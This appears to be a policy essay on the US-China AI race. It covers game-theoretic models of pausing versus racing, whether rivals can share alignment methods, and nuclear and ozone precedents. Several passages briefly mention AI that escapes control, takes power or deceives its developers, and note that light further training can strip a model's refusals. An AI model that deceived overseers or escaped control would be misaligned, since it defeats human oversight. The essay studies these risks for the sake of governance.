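They also mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, though the table doesn't reflect this. If racing together were worth less than 0 in the second row, the two states would be playing the game of chicken. Each would want to race if the other held back, and to hold back if the other raced. The danger would make each side more cautious, but also give it a reason to look reckless, in the hope that its rival would back down.

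Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, avoid choosing the order in advance. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They then vary the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence and the uncertainty about what it would take to build it. Four situations emerge:

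- In "safe harmony", the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause without needing to trust each other.
- In "trust", both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone.
- In "subversion", the state that is ahead pauses and the one that is behind races to overtake it.
- In "preemption", racing is the only stable outcome, even if both expect it to end badly.

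A trust dilemma is therefore possible, but only if both states' fear of losing control is large compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman's assumption of a decisive advantage increases both the fear and the prize, so it cannot by itself establish which is larger. Roussel and colleagues also find that preemption is most common when the two states are nearly equal, which is worrying if the United States leads China by only a few months. They think there is currently little room for a stable moratorium, although a smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about how to win would create more room.

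### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead long enough that the country can give up part of it and stay ahead. A country two years ahead would still lead by 18 months after a six-month pause. Most recent estimates put the American lead at well under a year, and several put it at six months or less, so the same pause could eliminate it. By his own account, a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. He warned in 2024 that China could catch up through theft unless American laboratories quickly improved their security.

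Even a government with a longer lead might be reluctant to slow down for safety, because it would not know exactly how far behind its rival was. Slowing down could also encourage the rival to speed up, as in the subversion case. The government might therefore put off using its lead for safety until it was too late.

The government would also have to care enough about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intended. In early 2025, its Department of Government Efficiency targeted for dismissal all federal employees on probation, including most of the government's AI staff. This evidence concerns only one administration's priorities. A president might act differently after seeing a dangerous system misbehave, but a plan that relies on priorities changing suddenly in the middle of a race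 could easily fail.

Aschenbrenner would offer China the deal when American victory was certain, so China would have to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce. This is the commitment problem in Powell's model. China would also be considering the offer when an attack was most tempting, and Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". He cites the agreement that limited the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent, but that agreement left the Soviet and Chinese arsenals in place.

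His argument is strongest for a country that has a long and secure lead, knows how long that lead is, and has leaders who fear losing control. Such a country could build superintelligence more safely than two countries in a close race. The United States does not clearly meet any of these conditions today, and racing harder to gain such a lead could cause the close race he considers most dangerous.

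### Would leaders who doubt the danger hold back?

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed about superintelligence, but leaders may not believe the warnings. In the example with risks of 10 and 20 per cent, a president who put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent would hold back only if the chance of China building superintelligence was even lower. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on international cooperation over AI, says there is no consensus on whether AI could seriously threaten survival. It adds that the perception of a race makes many countries wary of rules that might constrain them.

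Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing and will make a moratorium more likely. They cite public statements by leading researchers, including an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. Their evidence reflects the views of researchers and the public more than those of the officials who would decide on a moratorium.

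Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. A leader who does not expect a rival to build superintelligence has no reason to start a war to prevent it, but would also be less prepared for AI that escaped control. A government could also develop ordinary AI as fast as possible for economic and military reasons, and so build dangerous systems without ever deciding to race towards superintelligence.

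The hardest leaders to persuade would be those who believe in the prize for winning the race but not in the danger of losing control of the AI. They might still take the risk of war seriously, because it depends on what the rival believes and not on whether the AI would obey. The argument that winning would give a few people unlimited power might even encourage leaders who expect to be among them, although most citizens would see that outcome as harmful.

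### How much trust does restraint require?

Even if both governments accept that joint restraint would be best, each must decide what to do without being sure what the other will do. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. This supports their claim that even far from perfect inspections could make cooperation possible.

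The low figure depends on the small difference between racing together, which is worth 1, and holding back alone, which is worth 0. A state that expected its rival to use superintelligence to conquer it might value holding back alone at −20, and would then need to be more than 72 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. The threshold is higher in Katzke and Futerman's own example, where the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence. The United States builds it because it puts that chance at only 80 per cent.

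That example leaves out the danger of war. If building superintelligence also carried a separate 15 per cent risk of a war as bad as losing control, the risk of at least one of these disasters would be about 24 per cent, and holding back would be the better choice. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger when governments consider all the dangers of a race together.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough reassurance. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Inspections work best when military and civilian uses of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology is not already part of the wider economy.

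Military AI in general fails both conditions. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet them, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They concede that controlling such projects would become harder if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Critics of sabotage have pointed out that finding a data centre does not show what is happening inside it, and inspectors would face the same problem.

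Critics of racing disagree about how much enforcement an agreement to stop would need. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need little, because a rational state would have no reason to break an agreement that it trusted its rival to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small violations, and they note that few concrete proposals exist. Their position is more convincing if a short secret programme could give a cheater a decisive advantage, and that possibility is also Aschenbrenner's main reason for rejecting a treaty.

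The answer depends heavily on whether one country's decision affects the other's. In the example, the chance that China builds superintelligence is 20 per cent if the United States holds back. If American restraint, backed by inspections, reduced that chance to 5 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back, even without counting the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to have this kind of effect, because a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. The effect is most plausible if the rival is racing out of fear, since a rival that wanted to dominate might treat restraint as an opportunity.

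Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, and they think no rival is certain to. Their argument is compatible with Tan's, which applies only once a race is under way. If the rival is still undecided, a government that announces a race may create the situation in which restraint no longer works.

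## Can a state help a rival control its AI without helping it win?

Governments that cannot agree to slow down might still help each other make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues favour this. They expect that if one country learned to control superintelligence and shared its method, others would probably adopt it. Sharing would also signal a wish to avoid a race. But a rival that adopted the method would have controllable AI, which is what a government worried about domination fears most.

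### Why safer AI is often more useful AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the dilemma this creates. Artificial general intelligence with its own goals might take power from humanity, but a system that faithfully served its operators could let them subjugate everyone else. A would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions, so progress in preventing an AI takeover can make human misuse more likely.

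Training on human feedback, one of the best-known alignment techniques, shows how closely safety and usefulness are connected. People compare several answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites training on human feedback as an example of safety work that also improves performance.

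This training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but that would not reassure a rival. A government that trains its own models can leave the refusals out, and a small amount of further training can remove them from an existing model. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged a similar problem with constitutional AI, a method in which a model supplies most of the feedback instead of people. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, the researchers wrote that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

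Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think alignment must always increase misuse. An AI that served the interests of everyone it could affect would leave no outsiders for its operators to exploit. An AI that kept its designers' original goals even after they changed their minds would be harder for them to use in a long campaign of conquest, though its goals might eventually conflict with theirs. Because alignment comes in degrees, a system might also be obedient enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help anyone else seize it. None of these exceptions is likely to appeal to a government that wants AI to serve its own interests.

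They see more promise in robustness research, which makes AI behave reliably in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to trick it. Robustness makes it harder for criminals to get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. But helping a rival make its models robust would also close off military attacks that use deceptive inputs to disrupt its AI. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) lists such attacks among the military uses of AI that neither government is likely to give up.

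### When sharing is still worthwhile

Suppose a rival is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 30 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a state can share a method that reduces this chance to 10 per cent. In 20 cases out of 100, sharing would replace a catastrophe with a victory for the rival. Sharing is therefore worthwhile whenever the catastrophe would be worse than that victory, whether the method reduces the risk by 20 percentage points or by two. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as domination, as in the original illustration, sharing is worthwhile at any k (the weight a state gives to relative position) below 4.5, whereas a k of 0.25 was enough to make a state race. A government could thus have good reason both to race against its rival and to give it safety methods.

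Sharing the method is harder to justify if it also helps the rival win. Suppose both states in the original illustration race, and sharing reduces the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent but raises the rival's chance of winning, if catastrophe is avoided, from 50 to 55 per cent. Sharing is then worthwhile only if k is below about 2.4. If the rival's chance rises to 60 per cent instead, k must be below about 1.

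Sharing safety methods can also start a race that fear of catastrophe had prevented. In the original illustration, two states with k = 0 hold back because each racer adds ten percentage points of risk. If a shared method halves that figure, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10 per cent even though the technology is safer. Sharing is most clearly useful when a race is already under way. If the states are still holding back, sharing should come with an agreement to keep doing so.

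### Locks for an enemy's weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent people without authorisation from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this happened because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

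The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that political will is not enough, because a technology's complexity affects whether one state can pass it to another. An official can describe a simple lock in a conversation, but more complex systems depend on practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together, which can expose secrets. Such transfers therefore require trust between the specialists, which takes years to develop.

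American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust in the 1990s while working together to protect Russia's nuclear materials. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China, a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety, was eager to learn, and that the United States, which led in all three, was eager to resume collaboration. But the Clinton administration declined to share permissive action links with China, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Pakistan accepted training and equipment after 2001 but kept Americans away from its weapons, partly because it suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. A transfer can fail because the giver fears revealing too much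 or because the receiver fears sabotage.

Rivalry between great powers can apparently stop official cooperation even when neither side would gain much over the other. Better protection for nuclear material, for example, does little to change the balance of power. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

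Rendall and colleagues cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for sharing alignment methods. The comparison is imperfect because an alignment method can also make AI more capable, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The closest equivalent in AI may be security that prevents outsiders from stealing or running a model. Even sharing this would lose the United States some advantage over China, since better-protected Chinese models would be harder to spy on or sabotage.

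Ding's point about complexity also applies to AI. A research paper can explain the basic idea of training on human feedback, which China's laboratories already use. But making a new method work in the largest models might require engineers from both countries to work side by side, and they could easily learn more than how to keep the models safe.

### Which kinds of research are easiest to share?

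Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could advance the most capable AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Creates opportunities for harm |
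|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: agreed safety procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing facilities | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

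They conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for cooperation, although they do not rule out work on the others. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident. Verification can often be designed to reveal little as well. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed foreign observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Similarly, an AI inspector might confirm how much computing power a developer had used without seeing the model. To keep either side from hiding a way to cheat in the verification software, the two could publish its code and pay outsiders to find flaws.

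Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. This helped testers discover what models could do, but it also helped anyone who wanted to use them. Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon also require knowledge that governments keep secret. Tests of whether a model deceives its developers would reveal less about weapons, so they may be a better place to start.

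These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but don't compare its benefits. Protocols look safe partly because they add little new knowledge. The four areas don't include research on alignment itself, where the dilemma is most serious.

Much of the research on controlling AI is already public. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017. An official programme limited to published topics would therefore give a rival little that it could not already read. A state would lose ground mainly by sharing unpublished methods.

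### How the main forms of cooperation compare

Governments could also cooperate with little or no joint research. The table below compares six forms of cooperation. The entries on relative position are judgements based on how each measure would work.

| Measure | Shared danger it reduces | Likely effect on relative position | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | War through misunderstanding | Almost none | The other side may not believe the message |
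| Human control of nuclear use | Launch by a faulty or deceived AI | Small | Neither side can easily inspect the other's command systems |
| Shared evaluation methods | Dangerous abilities that nobody notices | Small to moderate, helping the side with weaker tests | Testing methods can improve performance |
| Shared alignment research | Loss of control | Possibly large, helping the side with less reliable AI | The same methods make AI more useful |
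| Inspections | Secret dangerous projects | Moderate, hurting the side with more valuable secrets | Inspectors may learn more than they need |
| Pause in development | Loss of control, and war over who will win | Possibly large, often helping the side that is behind | The two sides must agree on what to freeze |

A hotline gives both sides the same ability to explain themselves quickly. If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could warn Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing might suspect a trick, but it would lose little by listening. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Their governments also give up little by making that promise if neither wants to hand the decision to a machine.

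The measures that least affect the rivals' relative positions also do the least to prevent loss of control. A hotline might stop an escaped AI from causing a war, but it would not stop the escape. Alignment research and a pause could do more, but they are more likely to change who is ahead. Werbach considers frontier AI safety a shared interest comparable to preventing accidental nuclear escalation. But he points out that many dangerous abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and persuading people to become spies, also have military or intelligence value.

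Evidence of danger may be the best thing to share. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that one way for countries to build trust is through demonstrations of misalignment, which are experiments that show AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A convincing demonstration could make a rival more cautious without making its AI more obedient. The rival might suspect the evidence was meant to slow it down, so the experiment would be more persuasive if the rival's researchers could repeat it on their own models.

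Inspections can benefit one country more than the other even when both admit the same number of inspectors. Bucknall and colleagues note that inspectors checking a data centre's computing power could also learn about its hardware and security systems. Inspectors from the country with weaker technology have more to learn. Sealed devices that output only the answer to an agreed question would reduce this problem, but both countries would have to trust them.

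Which country benefits from a pause depends on what it freezes. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree not to build anything better than the best American model. China could keep working until it reached that limit, which would erase the American lead in seven months. If both stopped where they were, the United States would keep its better models, but China could use the time to build chip factories. If the United States kept building data centres during the pause, China might fear a sudden American advance when it ended. Each government could therefore think that the same pause favours the other. Freezing computing power as well would answer some of these objections, but it would require more inspections.

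### Could both powers reach advanced AI together?

Some proposals try to balance the gains directly. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control equally and receive equal shares of the profits through tax revenue. If the laboratory stayed at the forefront of AI, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would have reason to attack the other to keep it from pulling ahead.

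They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They conclude that China's progress gives the United States a reason to cooperate rather than race harder.

The original illustration supports them. Two evenly matched states would prefer a truce to a race at any k, because their chances of winning and losing cancel out. But if catastrophe is assumed to be ten times as bad as domination, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning a race that avoided catastrophe would prefer the race once k exceeded about 1.1. A country that believes it has a comfortable lead is therefore harder to persuade to accept the joint laboratory.

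But near-equality also makes racing tempting, as Roussel and colleagues found, because a small secret advance could put either state ahead. The runners can see whether their opponent has stopped, but the two governments would find this much harder to check. Near-equality therefore makes an agreement more attractive if it can be enforced, but more dangerous if it can't.

A joint laboratory would also do more to address the fear of domination than the fear of losing control. To keep the balance, it would have to stay ahead of every other developer, including private companies, and that need could push it to hurry. Two governments might supervise it more carefully than one, but they could also disagree over whether to stop.

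Sharing benefits is a less ambitious approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI, and possibly leading countries that want larger markets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international body with its own advanced AI could reduce the strategic consequences of falling behind. These arrangements could make losing less frightening for most countries, but they would reassure the United States and China less, because each worries about the other's military power as well as its share of the profits.

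A promise to share after winning is also hard to enforce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says such binding commitments are probably infeasible for technical reasons, which leaves voluntary pledges. Sharing computing power or access to current models before anyone wins would be more credible. This would resemble the side payments Grieco described, except that the shared resources could help the recipient win.

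### Can anyone verify that the gains are balanced?

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, and that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could inspect the same systems and still disagree about who was ahead.

Equal access to a model would not give the two countries equal power, because on Segal's figures for computing power, the United States could run about five times as many copies of it as China. China might demand more chips to make up the difference, while American officials might reply that China's factories already gave it an advantage in turning designs into weapons. Without an agreed way to weigh chips against factories, each side could sincerely believe it was getting the worse deal.

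Either country might also race in secret. Goldstein and Salib, like Katzke and Futerman, expect the largest projects to be hard to hide. They add that inspectors would need to watch only the best models, because lesser projects would matter less as long as the joint laboratory was clearly ahead. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, but acknowledge that its verification arrangements later broke down.

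Their answer is reasonable as long as progress depends on huge data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to end that dependence eventually. Even before then, a country could copy the joint model and improve it in secret.

By Powell's reasoning, however, inspectors would not need to prove that American and Chinese AI were equally good if both governments were confident that neither could disarm the other. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack leave considerable room for error in measuring AI. But if AI began to threaten those forces, even a small hidden lead could become intolerable.

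## How did rivals handle earlier shared dangers?

Governments have often weighed a joint benefit against their standing relative to rivals, and since 1945 the great powers have lived with nuclear weapons, which could ruin all of them. No government has yet had to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking the loss of control of its own.

### American policy towards Japan

In the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. The National Academies attribute this fear partly to stagnant productivity, large trade deficits and setbacks for American high-technology companies, and to Japan's success in the same areas. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno (1991) used this period to test whether concern for relative gains shaped American technology policy. Japan was a military ally, so on Grieco's account Washington should have worried relatively little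 about Japan's gains.

Mastanduno examined American disputes with Japan over fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. In November 1988, the two governments agreed to develop the FS-X fighter, a heavily modified version of the American F-16, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Critics in Washington objected that Japan would learn skills it could use to compete with American aircraft makers. The new Bush administration reopened the terms and restricted the technology that Japan would receive. In the satellite dispute, the United States could have imposed trade sanctions but did not do so after Japan accepted new rules in June 1990 on how it developed and bought satellites (Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema, 1999). In high-definition television, where American companies trailed, the administration rejected calls for a programme to catch up.

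Worry about an ally's gains could thus affect policy, but did not always. These cases are weaker evidence that governments give up joint benefits for relative position, because the FS-X project went ahead on terms that suited the United States better and the satellite agreement gave American companies a chance to sell more. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, criticises Mastanduno for treating any worry about unequal growth as concern for relative gains. Mastanduno himself wrote that "the immediate concern was not military security, but economic well-being." For Fearon, the worry counts only if leaders fear that the other state will later use its gains to coerce them. A government that only wants its own aircraft industry to prosper is pursuing an absolute gain.

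Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues that worries about relative gains should rarely stop trade altogether, even between rivals, because a state can arm against its partner's gains without using up its own unless the division is very unequal. But arms do not protect a state from a danger that falls on everyone, such as climate change.

### Climate, ozone and trade

The political scientist Frank Grundig (2006) compared cooperation on climate change, ozone depletion and trade to see how much concern for relative gains could explain. The comparison depends on whether cooperating states can keep others from sharing the benefit, as they can with the low tariffs of a trade pact but not with a stable climate.

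Snidal argued that concern for relative gains matters less when there are many states, because partners pull ahead of those that stay out. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a research proposal in the European Commission's CORDIS archive, argues that this conclusion fails for public goods. These benefit everyone, so states that stay out pull ahead by getting the benefit without contributing.

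Suppose there are ten states. Each state that cuts its pollution loses 3, and each cut brings every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If five states make cuts, each of them gains 5 − 3 = 2, while each of the other five gains 5. The table applies Grieco's formula with k = 2, comparing a participant with the average of the other nine states.

| What outsiders receive | Participant's gain | Outsider's gain | Participant's utility at k = 2 |
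|---|---|---|---|
| The full benefit, as with climate | 2 | 5 | −1.3 |
| Nothing, as with a trade pact | 2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| The full benefit, minus trade penalties worth 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.1 |

In the first row, a participant prefers no agreement, even though the agreement would make it better off in absolute terms. In the second row, the same concern about its position relative to others makes it more eager to join.

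Governments have completed several rounds of global trade talks, though often after long stalemates. On climate, the second phase of the Kyoto Protocol was meant to run from 2013 to 2020, but too few countries had ratified it until October 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day it ended.

A stable climate and an intact ozone layer are both public goods, yet governments did much better on ozone. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, changed what countries could expect if they stayed out, because it restricts trade between members and non-members. *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* covers these restrictions at length. A fund also helps developing countries comply. *Who will win the ozone game?* works out when such payments and sanctions can keep an agreement stable, and identifies the treaty's ten-year grace period for developing countries as a weakness.

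However, the comparison does not show how much positional concern hindered cooperation on climate. Even a state with k = 0 would be tempted to leave the agreement in the first row, because leaving would raise its gain from 2 to 4. Replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. Ordinary free-riding and high costs could explain most of the difference.

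Restraint in AI would be a public good of the same kind, since a country that kept building AI would share the safety created by other countries' restraint while gaining ground on them. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, would address this problem much as the ozone treaty did. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips and other inputs to countries that stayed out. These restrictions would put much more pressure on a country that depended on imported chips than on one that could make its own.

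### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). His plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to Hatz, the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

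The shared danger, a nuclear war, was still some years away in 1946. But only the United States had atomic bombs, so the Soviet Union already faced a threat from its rival. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had built a bomb and let inspectors into its territory. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, and its scientists would still have known how to make more. Moscow would therefore have had to rely on an American promise to disarm at the end, which is the commitment problem in Powell's model.

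Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that a rival will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a deal once American victory was clear would invite the same objection.

Fear of losing position was probably not the only reason support for the plan faded. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to growing Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The political scientist Matthew Rendall, in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Harry Truman as only half persuaded of international control and thinks Stalin never even considered it. If he is right, fairer terms might not have saved the plan.

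### The arms limits of the 1970s

Talks in the 1950s failed, and historians still dispute why. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and American officials said they could not enforce an agreement without them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors would spy as surely as a mouse goes for cheese. But Fearon cites research by Matthew Evangelista showing that most American officials thought an arms build-up would serve the country better than any agreement they could reach. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished".

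The first success came in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union, after six years of failed talks on banning all nuclear tests, banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Cheating was easy to see because each could detect an atmospheric test by the other without inspectors, and each could resume its own tests in response.

By then both countries were developing reconnaissance satellites, which could count missile launchers. This made it possible to negotiate SALT I, the 1972 agreements that limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. Both sides now faced the danger, because each could destroy the other. Missile defences added to the danger because a state might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the missiles its rival had left, and the rival might fire early to avoid being disarmed.

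Neither side stood to lose much relative to the other. The United States led in missile defence technology and the Soviet Union was adding missiles faster, so each accepted a limit where it had been gaining. The Soviet Union kept more land-based missiles, while the United States had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile. The two sides argued hard over which weapons to count, but the result was close to the balanced exchange Grieco recommended. It also preserved each side's ability to retaliate, so by Powell's reasoning small inequalities in the terms posed little danger to either.

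The contrast with 1946 suggests that rivals find it easier to limit a dangerous technology when neither has a large lead. Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar point about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they argue became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

But near parity and satellites arrived in the same period, so the contrast does not show which mattered more. The test ban came when the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which suggests that good verification can sometimes be enough without parity. The agreements were also modest. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whom Fearon cites, argue that American-Soviet arms control did not dramatically change what either side built. The superpowers had been able to share designs for locks on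 nuclear weapons a decade earlier, but they never came close to giving up the weapons.

### Why fear of the bomb did not bring lasting control

Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how a technology that could end civilisation comes into use and stays in use. "Macrosecuritisation" is the process by which people come to treat something as threatening all humanity and requiring extraordinary measures. Rendall builds on Nathan Sears's work on such threats.

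Part of his explanation is timing. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. By the time most agreed, countries had built armed forces, alliances and military plans around it, which made it hard to give up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

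Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, although a nuclear war would be far worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 per cent, and may accept that to prevent smaller wars. Over a century the risk is about 63 per cent. Every government in that century could reason the same way and leave most of the danger to its successors.

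Rendall does not think most citizens reason so coldly. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians saw a sizeable chance that nuclear war would kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. According to 1986 research by Howard Schuman and colleagues, people regarded nuclear war as a distant worry they could do nothing about.

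This explanation gives concern about relative position a smaller role than the Baruch Plan's failure might suggest. Rivalry helped to create the arsenals, but habit, cost and short terms of office could preserve them even when rivalry faded. The 1990s offer some support for this view, because the United States and Russia were on better terms than at any time since 1945 and cut their arsenals, but neither tried to eliminate them. A realist could answer that the rivalry never really ended, since Rendall (2022) writes that NATO expanded towards Russia's borders instead of reciprocating Moscow's overtures.

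Nuclear arms limits have also proved fragile. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States ignored a Russian offer to keep observing its limits, according to *One Year In*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that the two countries' arsenals were without major constraints for the first time in about 50 years. The treaty expired even though the two sides were still roughly equal and nuclear war would still have ruined both.

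Rivals have also relied on caution without any agreement. Waltz expected states to be so careful with nuclear weapons that the chance of war would be close to zero. Rendall doubts this because Waltz's own theory holds that states that behave badly tend to disappear. He argues that this process should favour great powers that seek influence, and that such states would take more risks. No nuclear war has happened since 1945, which is consistent with Waltz's confidence but also with an alarming annual risk.

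### What a failed agreement reveals

Rivals may fail to agree because one fears the other's relative gains, because both are holding out for better terms, or because they expect cheating. Fearon argues that scholars often confuse these causes. The table shows what would help tell them apart.

| Explanation | What the government is thinking | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | The rival will use its larger gains to coerce us | Leaders name a specific future threat and reject every way of dividing the gains |
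| Haggling | A better offer will come if we wait | Concessions arrive when waiting becomes expensive |
| Fear of cheating | The rival will secretly break its promise | Serious talks begin only after monitoring improves |

Fearon argues that relative gains prevent a deal only when states face a commitment problem like the one in Powell's model and cannot divide the gains in a way that keeps the balance between them. If they could divide the gains that way, no state would have a reason to refuse. Fearon therefore suspects that a relative-gains problem often requires a haggling problem as well. He allows an exception for cautious states that are so unsure how the gains will turn out that they prefer no deal to any division. This exception may fit AI better than trade, because nobody can predict what a given model or chip will be worth in five years.

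He models haggling as a contest of endurance. Two states could accept either of two deals, and both deals are better for both states than no deal, but each state prefers a different one and waits for the other to give in. If neither gives in at once, the average wait in years is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here the first state would receive x each year from its preferred deal and y from the other deal, while the second state would receive 1 − x and 1 − y. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which both states discount the future. If x is 1, y is 0, r is 0.1 and c₁ and c₂ are both 5, the average wait for a deal is one year. If the states care more about the future, so that r is 0.02, the average wait rises to five years. Caring more about the future may deter cheating, as institutionalists argued, but Fearon shows that it can also delay cooperation,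 since states have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will bind them for decades.

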